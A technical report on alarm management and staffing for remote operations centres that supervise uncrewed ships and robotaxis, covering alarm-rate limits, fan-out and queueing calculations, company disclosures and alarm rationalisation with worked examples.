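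An accident on a converted tanker gives some later support from a setting closer to shipping. The Ngujima-Yin, a floating oil production vessel off Western Australia, had an explosion and fire in April 2009 that injured nobody. In the six weeks around the accident, daily alarm counts ranged from 192 to 3,605. They always exceeded the target of about 150 and mostly exceeded 300. The operator's screen had room for only three lines of alarm detail. The Australian safety regulator concluded that nuisance alarms had overwhelmed the control room operator, who overlooked significant ones. But this is one vessel, which investigators examined because it had an accident, and other vessels may have had similar counts without one.

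### Tests of the ten-minute limits

After EEMUA published its limits, people in the industry questioned them, particularly the limit of ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) describes two separate concerns: whether plants can meet the limits and whether the limits suit human abilities.

In a 2004 study for the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, Reising, Downs and Bayn addressed the second concern by modelling how operators respond to alarms. They concluded that the limits of human cognition appear to support ten alarms in ten minutes. This is the most direct support for the flood line because it is based on what a person can do rather than on what plants have come to accept. But the result depends on how much time the model allows for each alarm, so it applies to a remote centre only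 if operators there need about that long. They also have to find the right ship among six, which adds time that a plant operator does not need.

Guy reports that only about a third of the 37 operator consoles the consortium studied met the alarm-rate limit for normal operation, and only two came close to meeting the limit of ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset. These results show that the upset limit is very hard to meet. They do not show whether it is too strict, because operators at the consoles that exceeded it may have coped or may have ignored most of the alarms.

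The evidence supports avoiding a sustained rate of 30 alarms an hour and treating ten alarms in ten minutes as near the most one person can follow. It does not support treating six an hour as safe and seven as unsafe. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* still lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice. This gives a plant a reason to follow the standard but adds no evidence for its alarm limits.

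### What the averages leave out

An average alarm rate can hide bursts. VanCamp gives the example of a plant that averages 16.5 alarms an hour, above its target of 12 but below the 18 at which its managers would act. The managers might not worry about that average, but a timeline of the same data shows long periods with unacceptable rates.

The limit on time in flood only partly solves this problem. Guy notes that ISA suggests assessing 30 days of data, and 1% of 30 days is 7.2 hours. A plant could therefore meet the target even if it had a five-hour flood every month, like the one at Milford Haven. For a remote centre, the longest flood and the largest number of alarms in any ten minutes are more informative than the monthly share of time in flood, because an operator has to deal with each flood as it happens.

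A count also treats all alarms as equal, though some need far more work than others. In one incident from the HSE survey, a new power-station operator received repeated high-temperature alarms from a pump bearing. He sent a colleague, who reported back twenty minutes later and shut the pump down. The delay caused £250,000 of damage. On-screen instructions would have told the operator to stop the pump at once, which takes seconds. The same alarm can take seconds or twenty minutes to handle, depending on what the operator knows and decides to do.

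EEMUA has a simple formula that takes this into account:

W = R × T,

where R is the average alarm rate, T the average time to respond and W the share of the operator's time that alarms take up. IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target of one alarm in ten minutes by expecting an operator to need about ten minutes to evaluate the situation, act and see the reading turn back. With those figures W is 1, so alarms would fill the whole shift and leave no time for anything else. At the outer limit W would be 2, which is impossible if the operator handles alarms one at a time.

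The usual limits therefore make sense only if operators handle most alarms much faster, or do other work while they wait for a reading to recover. If each alarm occupies the operator for three minutes, W is 0.3 at the target and 0.6 at the outer limit. A remote centre should measure its own handling times before adopting either rate. At the flood line of ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator has one minute for each, which is enough to read an alarm and decide whether it can wait, but rarely enough to deal with its cause.

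IChemE Safety Centre states that its alarm benchmarks apply to process industries with centralised control rooms, and that other industries need to calibrate them. An operator in such a room usually knows one plant well and can send a colleague to inspect a pump, whereas an operator supervising six ships has to keep track of six sets of equipment and has nobody to send. Even in the process industry, HSE warns that communication often suffers when a company centralises control, and that operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant.

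The shipping industry has begun to collect its own alarm data. Lloyd's Register (2024), a ship classification society, recorded alarm loads on bridges and in engine control rooms and surveyed watchkeepers. The watchkeepers were aboard the ships, so their answers are more useful for identifying needless alarms than for estimating how many alarms a person ashore can handle.

### Converting the limits for a fleet

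The guides set their limits per operator, although a plant with a single operator can easily treat them as limits for the plant. VanCamp stresses that a correct count includes only the new alarms presented to a particular operator. When one person supervises several ships, the ships have to share that person's limit:

alarms allowed per ship = alarms allowed per operator ÷ number of ships.

At a limit of six alarms an hour, an operator supervising six ships can accept one an hour from each. The three ships in Massterly's trial could each send two an hour if all their alarms went to one person. The table compares this shared limit with the mistake of allowing each ship one alarm every ten minutes, which is the rate for a whole plant.

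| Ships per operator | Allowed per ship, per hour | Allowed per ship, per day | Operator's hourly total if every ship sends one in ten minutes | Share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 144 | 6 | almost none |
| 3 | 2 | 48 | 18 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 1 | 24 | 36 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 14 | 60 | 42% |

Ten ships that each meet the plant target send their operator ten alarms in ten minutes on average, which is the edge of a flood. Since the number varies by chance, many intervals will go over the edge. The last column assumes that alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, in which case the Poisson distribution gives the probability as

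P(more than 10) = 1 − Σ e^(−m) m^k ÷ k!, summed over k from 0 to 10,

where m is the average number in ten minutes. With only five ships at the plant target, the operator receives 30 alarms an hour, and 1.4% of ten-minute periods already have more than ten.

These percentages are optimistic because real alarms cluster. One fault on a ship can set off several alarms, and bad weather or a failed satellite service can affect several ships at once. By the same formula, six ships that share the limit properly would almost never cause a flood by coincidence. If their operator still gets floods, the designer should look for common causes and for faults that trigger many alarms, because lowering the average alarm rate further would do little.

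The limits for bursts do not divide in the same way. Splitting ten alarms among six ships gives each fewer than two, and a ship with a serious fault can hardly keep to that. It is more realistic to let any one ship use the whole allowance during an upset, and to arrange for the others to need nothing from the operator in the meantime. Time in flood, however, adds up across ships. If each of six ships is in flood 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be in flood nearly 6% of the time. To keep the operator's total time in flood to 1%, each ship can be in flood for only about 0.17% of the time, or a little over an hour a month.

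The designer also has to decide what to count. Process plants count alarms, but assistance requests and navigation warnings take up a remote operator's time too. If an operator with six ships answers three such requests an hour, only three alarms an hour remain for the whole fleet, or one from each ship every two hours. With six ships, the collision detector in the earlier invented example would alone take up about two-thirds of the operator's daily target.

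The control-room limit of six alarms an hour doesn't convert usefully to robotaxi requests if they are quick to answer. Waymo's staffing works out at about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, so under that limit each vehicle could ask for help only about once in seven hours. If a typical request takes half a minute to answer, six an hour would occupy the agent for just 5% of the time, and the limit would be far too strict. For ship alarms that each keep the operator busy for twenty minutes, the limit would be too loose, because three of them fill an hour.

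## Calculating how many machines one operator can supervise

Handling times differ so much between ships and robotaxis that a designer working out how many machines one person can supervise has to add up the operator's time as well as count alerts.

### Adding up the operator's time

EEMUA's formula for one operator, alarm rate times response time, extends easily to a fleet. The load on a remote operations centre, counted in fully occupied operators, is

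load = machines × alerts per machine per hour × handling time in hours.

Dividing the load by the number of operators on duty gives their utilisation, the share of their working time that tasks occupy.

In an invented example, each ship in a fleet raises one machinery alarm every four hours, and each alarm occupies the operator for twenty minutes. One ship therefore takes up a twelfth of the operator's time, and six ships take up half. If the ships also send other kinds of alert, the designer calculates the load from each kind and adds the loads together. The collision detector in the earlier invented example sent about 16 alerts a day from each ship. If each alert took one minute to check, the operator's utilisation with six ships would rise from 50% to about 57%. Reports, handovers and other planned duties add to this load.

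### Fan-out

Robotics researchers arrived at almost the same calculation by asking how long a robot can work without help. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot's performance declines while its user ignores it. Neglect time is how long the robot can go before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to put it right. Together they give the share of the user's time that one robot takes, which Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand:

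attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time).

Fan-out is the inverse:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time.

The invented ship runs by itself for 220 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of attention. Its attention demand is 20 ÷ 240, or one twelfth, which is the same as its load, so its fan-out is 12. Fan-out in this sense is the number of machines that would keep one operator busy 100% of the time. It is an upper limit, and a centre that assigned each operator that many machines would have no slack.

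A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can be left alone for longer, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. They also imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic, which might run by itself for a long time but could take so long to instruct that the user would be worse off. Similarly, a ship that sends one long, complicated request instead of several short ones may not save the operator any time.

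Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), found that neglect time is easy to overestimate. They first measured how long a robot could work towards a random goal before it stalled, but real users stepped in much sooner. Users redirected the robot when they saw a dead end coming, and they often set it shorter goals because they did not trust it to sort out small problems. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. A designer who counts only the alerts that a ship raises will also overestimate neglect time, because operators who do not fully trust the alerts will check the ship unprompted.

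Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: monitoring the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering a command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. An interaction time measured with one ship is therefore likely to be an underestimate for an operator supervising six. In Olsen and Wood's experience, entering the command is a minor part of the total when there are several robots, so quicker controls would not raise fan-out much.

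### When machines have to wait

The basic fan-out formula works only if the operator turns to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting. It may wait because the operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. Their version is

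fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the hypothetical ship waits ten minutes before anyone notices its problem and another ten in the queue, its fan-out falls from 12 to 6.5.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, in one session with seven events that called for a new plan and another with 13. The participants had one of four kinds of decision support, with three people for each kind:

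- a text table of the schedule
- the same information as a timeline
- a timeline that also flagged busy periods ahead and suggested changes to avoid them
- a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits that began because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. These waits made up 63% of all the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell counted in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Typically, a participant forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area.

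When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the calculated fan-out for the busier session fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision support. It fell least in the group with automatic arming and firing. The group that received suggestions about busy periods struggled most, because its members fixated on improving the future schedule and overlooked drones that needed immediate help. With only three people in each group, these comparisons are weak evidence, but they suggest caution about alerts that warn an operator of future workload.

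A good alert can shorten the time a problem goes unnoticed, which was the largest delay in this experiment, but it cannot shorten the queue. The formula is of little use for predicting queues, because Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits with four drones, and a fifth would have made the queue longer. They present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. To estimate the queue for a fleet of another size, a designer needs queueing theory, which calculates waiting time from the load.

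### The 70% limit

Designers often plan for a utilisation of no more than about 70%. Cummings and Mitchell write that several studies have shown significantly worse performance above that level. They cite a 2007 study of operator capacity by Cummings and Guerlain, a 1983 book by Rouse on engineering models of people working with machines, and Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. Two of the three appear from their titles to be mainly about models, so the figure may be based as much on mathematics as on observed mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell also call utilisation a gross measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of interaction, so 70% of a shift spent approving simple requests counts the same as 70% spent diagnosing engine faults.

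Queueing theory gives a separate reason for leaving some slack. For one operator who takes alerts in order of arrival,

mean wait = handling time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is utilisation. This version of the formula is for alerts that arrive at random and for handling times that vary widely.

| Utilisation | Mean wait if handling takes 1 minute | Mean wait if handling takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
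| 50% | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| 70% | 2.3 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 80% | 4 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3 hours |

The wait grows faster and faster as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70%. A 70% limit is reasonable if requests are short and can wait a couple of minutes, but it is far too high for one operator with long ship alarms. In the invented fleet, it would allow eight ships, whose alarms would wait 40 minutes on average.

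The pump alarm described earlier had an allowable response time of nine minutes. If the operator needs three of them to diagnose the fault and send the command, the alarm can wait for six. The share of alarms that wait longer than a time t is

u × e^(−(1 − u) × t ÷ handling time).

With six ships and a utilisation of 50%, 43% of alarms would wait more than six minutes. Even at a utilisation of 10%, about 8% would. Cutting the fleet is therefore a poor way to keep urgent alarms from waiting. The operator has to be able to interrupt a less urgent task when an urgent alarm arrives, or a second person has to be free to handle it.

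Very low utilisation is also a problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators can lose track of a situation through boredom and complacency as well as overload.

### Sharing requests among a pool of operators

A larger centre can let any free operator take the next request. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,200 vehicles, each vehicle sends 0.5 requests an hour, and each request takes one minute to handle. The centre therefore receives 600 requests an hour. That is 600 minutes of work, enough to occupy 10 operators full time. With exactly 10 operators, the queue would tend to grow without limit, because operators could never make up time spent idle. With 14 operators, utilisation is 10 ÷ 14, or 71%.

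The Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges, gives the probability that a request has to wait:

P(wait) = A ÷ (A + B),

where

A = (L^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − L)

B = Σ L^k ÷ k!, summed over k from 0 to c − 1.

L is the load and c the number of operators. For L = 10 and c = 14, A is about 4,015 and B about 19,041, so P(wait) is about 17%. The mean wait over all requests, including those that an operator takes at once, is

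mean wait = P(wait) × handling time ÷ (c − L),

or 0.174 × 60 ÷ 4 = 2.6 seconds. About 2% of requests wait longer than half a minute.

The centre could instead give each of the 14 operators a fixed group of about 86 vehicles. Their utilisation would still be 71%, but the mean wait would be 150 seconds. The table shows the same comparison for other numbers of operators.

| Operators | Utilisation | Requests that wait, pooled | Mean wait, pooled | Mean wait, fixed groups |
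|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 41 s | 600 s |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 13 s | 300 s |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 6 s | 200 s |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 2.6 s | 150 s |
| 16 | 63% | 6% | 0.6 s | 100 s |

Pooling helps because no request waits while any operator is free. With fixed groups, three vehicles may be waiting for one operator while several others are idle. To bring the mean wait down to 2.6 seconds with fixed groups, the centre would need about 240 operators with five vehicles each.

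The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long, that any operator can take any request, and that each request stays in the queue until an operator answers it.

Handling times may vary less than an exponential distribution implies. In that distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, but interactions in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment lasted 81.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 57.6 seconds. With a single operator, the mean wait is proportional to 1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)², so variation like that in the experiment would reduce the 150-second wait to about 112 seconds.

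The assumption about arrivals is more dangerous, because requests can cluster as ship alarms do, for example when a road closes. If the request rate rose by 40%, the load would reach 14, and the queue would grow for as long as the higher rate lasted. A centre should base its staffing on its busiest hour. Bursts within that hour need separate measures, which a later section describes.

Operators on duty also spend time away from their desks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, according to its letter to US Senator Edward Markey. Under that rule, keeping 14 desks occupied takes about 16 people, not counting cover for lunch breaks.

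### What pooling costs

An operator in a pool usually knows nothing about the vehicle that sends the next request. An operator with a fixed group may remember that a car has been stuck behind the same lorry for ten minutes, or that a ship's oil pressure has been drifting since the morning. Without that knowledge, the pool operator needs extra time to understand the situation, which Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it separately, because mouse movements showed when a participant selected a drone but not when the participant had understood its situation.

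In the worked example, if unfamiliarity adds 20 seconds to each one-minute request, the load rises to 13.3 and the pooled mean wait to about 96 seconds, which is still shorter than the 150 seconds with fixed groups. If it adds 24 seconds, the 14 operators can no longer keep up. A centre with more operators could handle a larger increase, but it would be paying for the extra operators only to make up for the lost familiarity.

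For a question about traffic cones, the camera picture probably contains nearly everything the operator needs, so pooling operators is clearly better. Pooling is less clearly better for ships, because the history of a fault matters and reorientation may take minutes. Ship centres also have fewer people to pool. In the invented fleet, the mean wait would be 20 minutes if two operators had six ships each, and just under seven minutes if they shared all twelve, provided that handling an alarm still took 20 minutes. A sensible compromise is to send each alarm to the operator who knows the ship if that person is free, and otherwise to a colleague who has followed the same ships at least in outline.

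### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo's staffing figures of February 2026, about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, are not enough to estimate workload without the number of requests and the time each one takes. If agents spent 30 seconds on each request and were busy 70% of the time, they would handle about two requests per vehicle per hour. If each request took five minutes, agents busy for the same 70% of the time would handle one request per vehicle about every five hours.

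Seventy agents can provide at most 70 hours of attention per hour, which averages 84 seconds for each of the 3,000 vehicles, or 2.3% of its time. The limit is higher for vehicles in service, since some of the fleet is presumably parked or charging at any moment. The actual average could be far below the limit, because a company may keep spare agents for busy hours and emergencies.

The 70 agents are also divided by skill. Waymo explains in its letter to Markey that the system matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of request. The 70 include the separate team for emergencies, whose tasks surely take much longer than the few seconds Waymo gives for a typical interaction. This division makes each pool smaller, so the centre loses some of the benefit shown in the table above.

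On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, among other things, how often their vehicles call for help and how many vehicles each operator covers. All seven refused to disclose how often remote operators help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility argued that companies do not measure the frequency in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called its request rates and its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential business information.

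Markey's office wants the frequency of help requests as a measure of how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replies that the raw number is not material to that question because its vehicles sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. A request that the vehicle resolves may take none of an agent's time, so a designer who entered every request into the Erlang C formula would overestimate the waiting time. But an agent who has begun to study the scene has still spent time on it, even if the vehicle then proceeds without help. A useful disclosure would therefore give the number of requests that reach an agent and the time agents spend on them, including the ones they never finish.

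Some of the replies do show how companies manage the load:

- Zoox monitors its operators' utilisation across its centres in real time. If necessary, it brings in more operators, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders.
- Tesla has its operators watch a queue of help requests, and software assigns each vehicle to one of them. In rare cases an operator may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which would occupy that person completely.
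- Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect to a vehicle and to resolve a request. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%.

Zoox's approach is the most useful for a designer because it adjusts both sides of the calculation while the service is running, though the company does not say what level of utilisation prompts an adjustment. Motional's figures describe the mix of requests, not their number, but they are a reason not to rely on old measurements. If requests about simple obstacles have gone and the harder ones remain, the average handling time may have risen even though the vehicles have improved.

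Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, disclosed more in November 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and the company reported roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. An attention demand of 2 to 4% gives a fan-out of 25 to 50. At the stated staffing, utilisation would have been between 30% and 80%. These figures are historical and describe a different system from any in service today, but they show that outsiders could check a company's staffing if it published just its rate of remote assistance and its ratio of assistants to cars.

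### Ratios for ships, shuttles and drones

The best-known ratio for ships is MUNIN's six per operator. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe recalls helping to plan the project's shore centre, where operators would actively monitor up to six ships "during relaxed conditions". By his account, six was the design maximum. A later simulator trial with one, three and six ships, covered in the section on measuring workload, is better evidence of what operators can do.

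The number of ships one operator can supervise depends on the conditions assumed in the calculation. In the invented fleet, six ships with one alarm each every four hours take up half of the operator's time. If bad weather doubled the alarm rate, the same six ships would take up all of it. Porathe's answer, as described earlier, is to have the ship carry out its own plan unless the operator overrules it. He wants operators to make decisions one to ten minutes ahead, never in a split second. But with a mean wait of 20 minutes, the operator would often get to an alarm after the ship had acted. One operator could therefore supervise six ships only if the ships could safely handle most situations by themselves.

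Stewart Birrell, who directs Coventry University's transport research centre, says that five road vehicles per operator keep operations efficient without overwhelming the person, far fewer than Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent. The two figures describe different jobs. Birrell's operator monitors several vehicles at once, whereas Waymo's agents watch no vehicle until a request arrives. Continuous monitoring takes time even when nothing goes wrong, so a company that adds it to an agent's duties must assign each agent fewer vehicles.

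The range is even wider in drone research, where Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one operator controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending on how much the automation did. In their own experiment, each participant always supervised four drones. When the mission required 13 new plans instead of seven, participants took significantly longer to notice problems, and drones waited significantly longer in the queue. A centre that bases its ratio on quiet days will therefore need a rule for busy ones, such as handing some machines to a colleague or, as Zoox does, taking some out of service.

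## Deciding which alerts should exist and how urgent each is

A centre can reduce its operators' load without taking machines out of service if it stops sending alerts that need no action. Alarm rationalisation is the documented review of each candidate alarm to decide whether it should exist, what response it requires and what priority it has. Asger Schliemann-Haug, who leads the alarm research at Lloyd's Register, says in its *From research to regulation* (2026) that this work is meant to give the crew a realistic chance to respond, although many people first take it for a colouring exercise.

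### Writing the alarm philosophy

The reviewers first need an alarm philosophy, a document that sets out for the whole system what counts as an alarm, how to assign priorities and who may add, change or remove alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that sites without a clear philosophy end up with inconsistent names and priorities. They may also get several alarms of similar priority from one fault, some for its cause and some for its effects.

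A remote operations centre's alarm philosophy also has to specify how many alerts each ship or vehicle may send, how long an alert may wait for a busy operator, and which fallback states each machine can enter by itself. Process plants usually have three priorities (low, medium and high), whereas the IMO specifies four for a ship's bridge. A centre that uses the plant scale has to state how the two scales correspond, or the same condition may look more urgent aboard than ashore.

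The philosophy also needs a scale for consequences. Solvay's chemical plant at Pasadena, Texas, based its scale on the company's existing rules for rating risks to people, the environment, equipment, quality and production. Alarm reviewers and hazard analysts then rated consequences in the same way (Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, *From alarm floods to highly protected status*). The team developed its philosophy in a two-day workshop after one day of training, so developing a philosophy takes little time compared with the alarm review.

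### Listing the candidates and choosing the reviewers

Candidate alarms for a new machine come from hazard studies and design drawings. An existing machine's control system already has a list of alarms, though often nobody knows why a particular one is there. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a guide from a company that sells rationalisation software and services, recommends also reviewing sensors that have no alarm, because one of them may indicate a problem better than an existing alarm does. The list should include the messages that devices send about their own health, which often make up much of the alarm traffic. A robotaxi company should also add every type of assistance request.

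Ships have many alarms. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) found that alarms took up an average of about 32% of the automation system's input and output points on seven recently built ships. They also surveyed 65 officers on 15 other ships. Of the ten most typical alarms officers could recall, only 29% required them to take positive action. Bransby and Jenkinson's survey of control rooms in the 1990s found a similar share, 26%. Both shares depend on what people remembered, so they are only a rough guide to how many alarms a review could remove.

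Emerson suggests a core team of process engineers and two operators from different shifts, with safety, maintenance and instrument specialists joining when needed. An independent facilitator keeps the discussion to the rules. A remote centre's team also needs people who know the autonomy software and the data link. At Solvay, senior operators could identify redundant alarms and say which alarm would come first in a sequence.

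Reviewing alarms takes a lot of time. Emerson estimates that a typical plant unit can occupy two operators, a supervisor and two engineers for up to eight weeks. Solvay's team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months, meeting twice a month for at most 5.5 hours each time. That leaves about 26 seconds of meeting time per alarm, so the team must have prepared many records beforehand or decided on similar alarms in groups. Fleets of identical cars or sister ships have an advantage because one review can cover them all.

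### What to record for each alarm

The reviewers fill in the same record for every candidate:

- the likely cause, and how the operator can confirm it
- the consequence if nobody responds
- the action the operator should take
- the allowable response time
- the setpoint
- the priority.

Rockwell Automation, another supplier of control systems, has a nine-step procedure in which any of the first four steps can eliminate a candidate alarm. Reviewers check that the candidate meets the definition of an alarm, establish the consequence of inaction, document the cause and corrective action, and record the response time. They assign a priority only if the candidate passes these steps, so they don't debate the urgency of alarms that should not exist.

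Requiring each alarm to call for an operator action eliminates many candidates. Emerson does not count acknowledging the alarm, watching the control system work or writing in a logbook as an action, because none of these affects the problem. It also requires each alarm to be unique and relevant to the machine's current state. If two alarms warn of the same event, the reviewers keep the better indicator. A low-pressure alarm on a pump is relevant only while the pump should be running.

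The record for a remote centre should include the expected number of alarms per machine per day and the handling time. Without them, reviewers could approve alarms that are each sensible but together are more than an operator can handle. Emerson calls it a waste of time to ponder how probable an alarm is. That advice suits a decision about one alarm, but a fleet's designer also has to consider the total.

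### Setting priority from consequence and time

Operators use priorities to decide which of several alarms to handle first. Reviewers usually set each alarm's priority with a matrix that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available to prevent it. The matrix below is an invented example with separate time ranges for ships and cars.

| Allowable response time | Minor consequence | Serious consequence | Severe consequence |
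|---|---|---|---|
| Short (ship under 15 min, car under 2 min) | Medium | High | High |
| Moderate (ship 15–60 min, car 2–10 min) | Low | Medium | High |
| Long (ship over 60 min, car over 10 min) | Low | Low | Medium |

Emerson advises reviewers to rate severity by the direct consequence alone and to assume that unaffected equipment works as designed. Otherwise reviewers could trace almost any fault to a disaster, and most alarms would become high priority. Some companies add a fixed rule for the worst cases. E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* gives the example of assigning the highest priority to every alarm for an immediate danger to life or health.

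The usual target is that about 80% of the alarms that sound are low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. An operator who supervises six ships and receives six alarms an hour would get about seven high-priority alarms a day, or roughly one per ship. Like the alarm-rate limits, these shares are probably based largely on committee members' practical experience.

The shares are a useful check on the review, but reviewers should not adjust priorities just to meet them. If a centre turned half of its low-priority alarms into log entries, the high-priority share would rise from 5% to about 8%, although operators would be better off. VanCamp allows for some variation, suggesting that a site act when low-priority alarms fall below 50% of the total, medium ones exceed 25% or high ones exceed 15%.

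### Checking that a remote operator has time to act

An alarm is useful only if the operator can respond before it is too late. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* recommends comparing the time available with the time people need for detection, diagnosis, planning and action. Remote supervision adds the data link and the queue, so the test becomes

allowable response time > detection + transmission + waiting + orientation + action.

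Timing starts when the reading passes the setpoint. Detection is the time the equipment takes to confirm the reading and issue the alarm. Transmission is the time the alarm takes to reach the operator plus the time the command takes to reach the machine. Waiting is the time until an operator is free and notices the alarm. Orientation is the time the operator needs to work out which machine has the problem and what is happening, and action is the time needed to choose and send the command. The allowable response time already allows for the machine's own response, as in the earlier pump example.

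Average times are not enough for this test. Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* compares the time available with the maximum time an operator takes to respond. The time an alarm waits for the operator has no fixed maximum, so the designer has to choose an acceptable risk of it waiting too long. In the hypothetical fleet of six ships, 1% of alarms would wait more than two and a half hours if the operator handled them in order of arrival.

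High-priority alarms wait much less if they can interrupt other work. Suppose they make up 5% of that fleet's alarms and take as long to handle as the rest. They then occupy the operator only 2.5% of the time, so about one in 40 would have to wait for another high-priority alarm.

If an alarm fails the test, the designer can sometimes trigger it earlier, though this causes more false alarms. A larger tank or a second pump may delay the consequence. If these measures do not gain enough time, an alarm is the wrong safeguard, and the machine has to act by itself or enter a fallback state. The HSE went further in its 1997 recommendations, quoted by Human Factors 101, and advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

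Some companies nonetheless rely on alarms to reduce the risk of a major accident. HSE treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out the command as one safety function. If a company claims this function reduces the risk by a factor of more than ten, the function has to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems. A factor of ten means the function fails at most once in ten times it is needed. In the earlier pump example, about 8% of alarms waited too long even at a utilisation of 10%, so delays alone would account for most of the permitted failures, even if the operator made no mistakes.

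### Four worked examples

All the figures in this table are invented, apart from those that follow from the earlier staffing example.

| | Falling oil pressure, uncrewed ship | Brief loss of one satellite link, ship | Uncertain lane closure, robotaxi | Door left open, robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failed pump or leak | Antenna briefly blocked | Confusing layout of cones | Passenger walked away |
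| Consequence if nobody acts | Engine damage and loss of propulsion (severe) | None while the other link works | Car blocks the lane (minor) | Car cannot leave and blocks the lane (minor) |
| Operator's action | Start standby pump | None | Confirm whether the lane is closed | Send a field worker |
| Setpoint or trigger | Below 3.0 bar; normal is 4.5 | No signal for 5 s | Car has stopped and cannot choose a path | Door still open after 30 s |
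| Allowable response time | 90 s | Not applicable | 60 s | 5 min |
| Time needed | Over 3 min, without waiting | Not applicable | 52 s | 1 min 47 s |
| Decision | Automatic action | Log entry | Assistance request, medium priority | Alarm, low priority |

In the first example, a ship's diesel engine loses lubricating-oil pressure, and the bearings will be damaged unless the standby pump starts within 90 seconds. Detecting the fault takes five seconds and transmitting the alert takes two. The operator then needs two minutes to get oriented and one minute to act. The total is 3 minutes 7 seconds even if the operator is free at once, so extra staff would not help. Raising the alarm setpoint would gain a few seconds at most after a sudden pump failure. The ship therefore has to start the standby pump itself.

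The reviewers also have to decide in advance what the ship should do if the pressure does not recover, because an operator would have no time to choose during the failure. Stopping the engine protects its bearings, but near rocks it could lead to the loss of the ship. ABS warns that automatic slowdowns and shutdowns can occur at critical moments, as on the Viking Sky, and leave the crew little time to override them. The automatic action should therefore depend on the ship's position. In open water the ship could stop the engine, while close to shore it could keep the engine running at reduced power, even if this causes some damage.

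Once the standby pump is running, the ship has no spare, and the operator may have to decide whether to turn away. If the ship is an hour from a narrow channel and needs 20 minutes to turn away safely, the operator has 40 minutes to decide. The need for that decision justifies a separate alarm. Following Emerson's advice, the reviewers don't assume that the standby pump will fail too. They rate the loss of the spare as serious, which gives the alarm medium priority.

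When the ship's own structure blocks an antenna, the satellite link drops for 20 seconds and traffic moves automatically to the other link. Nobody needs to act, so the ship just logs the event. If this happened 12 times a day on each of six ships, alarms for it would account for half of the operator's daily target of 144 alarms. The reviewers could give a ten-minute outage a low-priority alarm, because the operator can postpone a manoeuvre that depends on contact with the shore. If both links fail, the ship enters its fallback state and equipment ashore raises the alarm.

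For the car that is unsure about the lane, detection and transmission take one second each, and orientation and action take ten seconds each. In the earlier example with 14 pooled operators, about 2% of requests waited more than 30 seconds, so allowing 30 seconds for waiting brings the total to 52 seconds. If each operator had a fixed group of cars instead, about 62% of requests would wait more than 30 seconds, and the request would fail the test. The request's priority should also depend on where the car is. If the car is on a railway crossing, the consequence would be severe, and the car would need a way to clear the tracks without waiting for advice.

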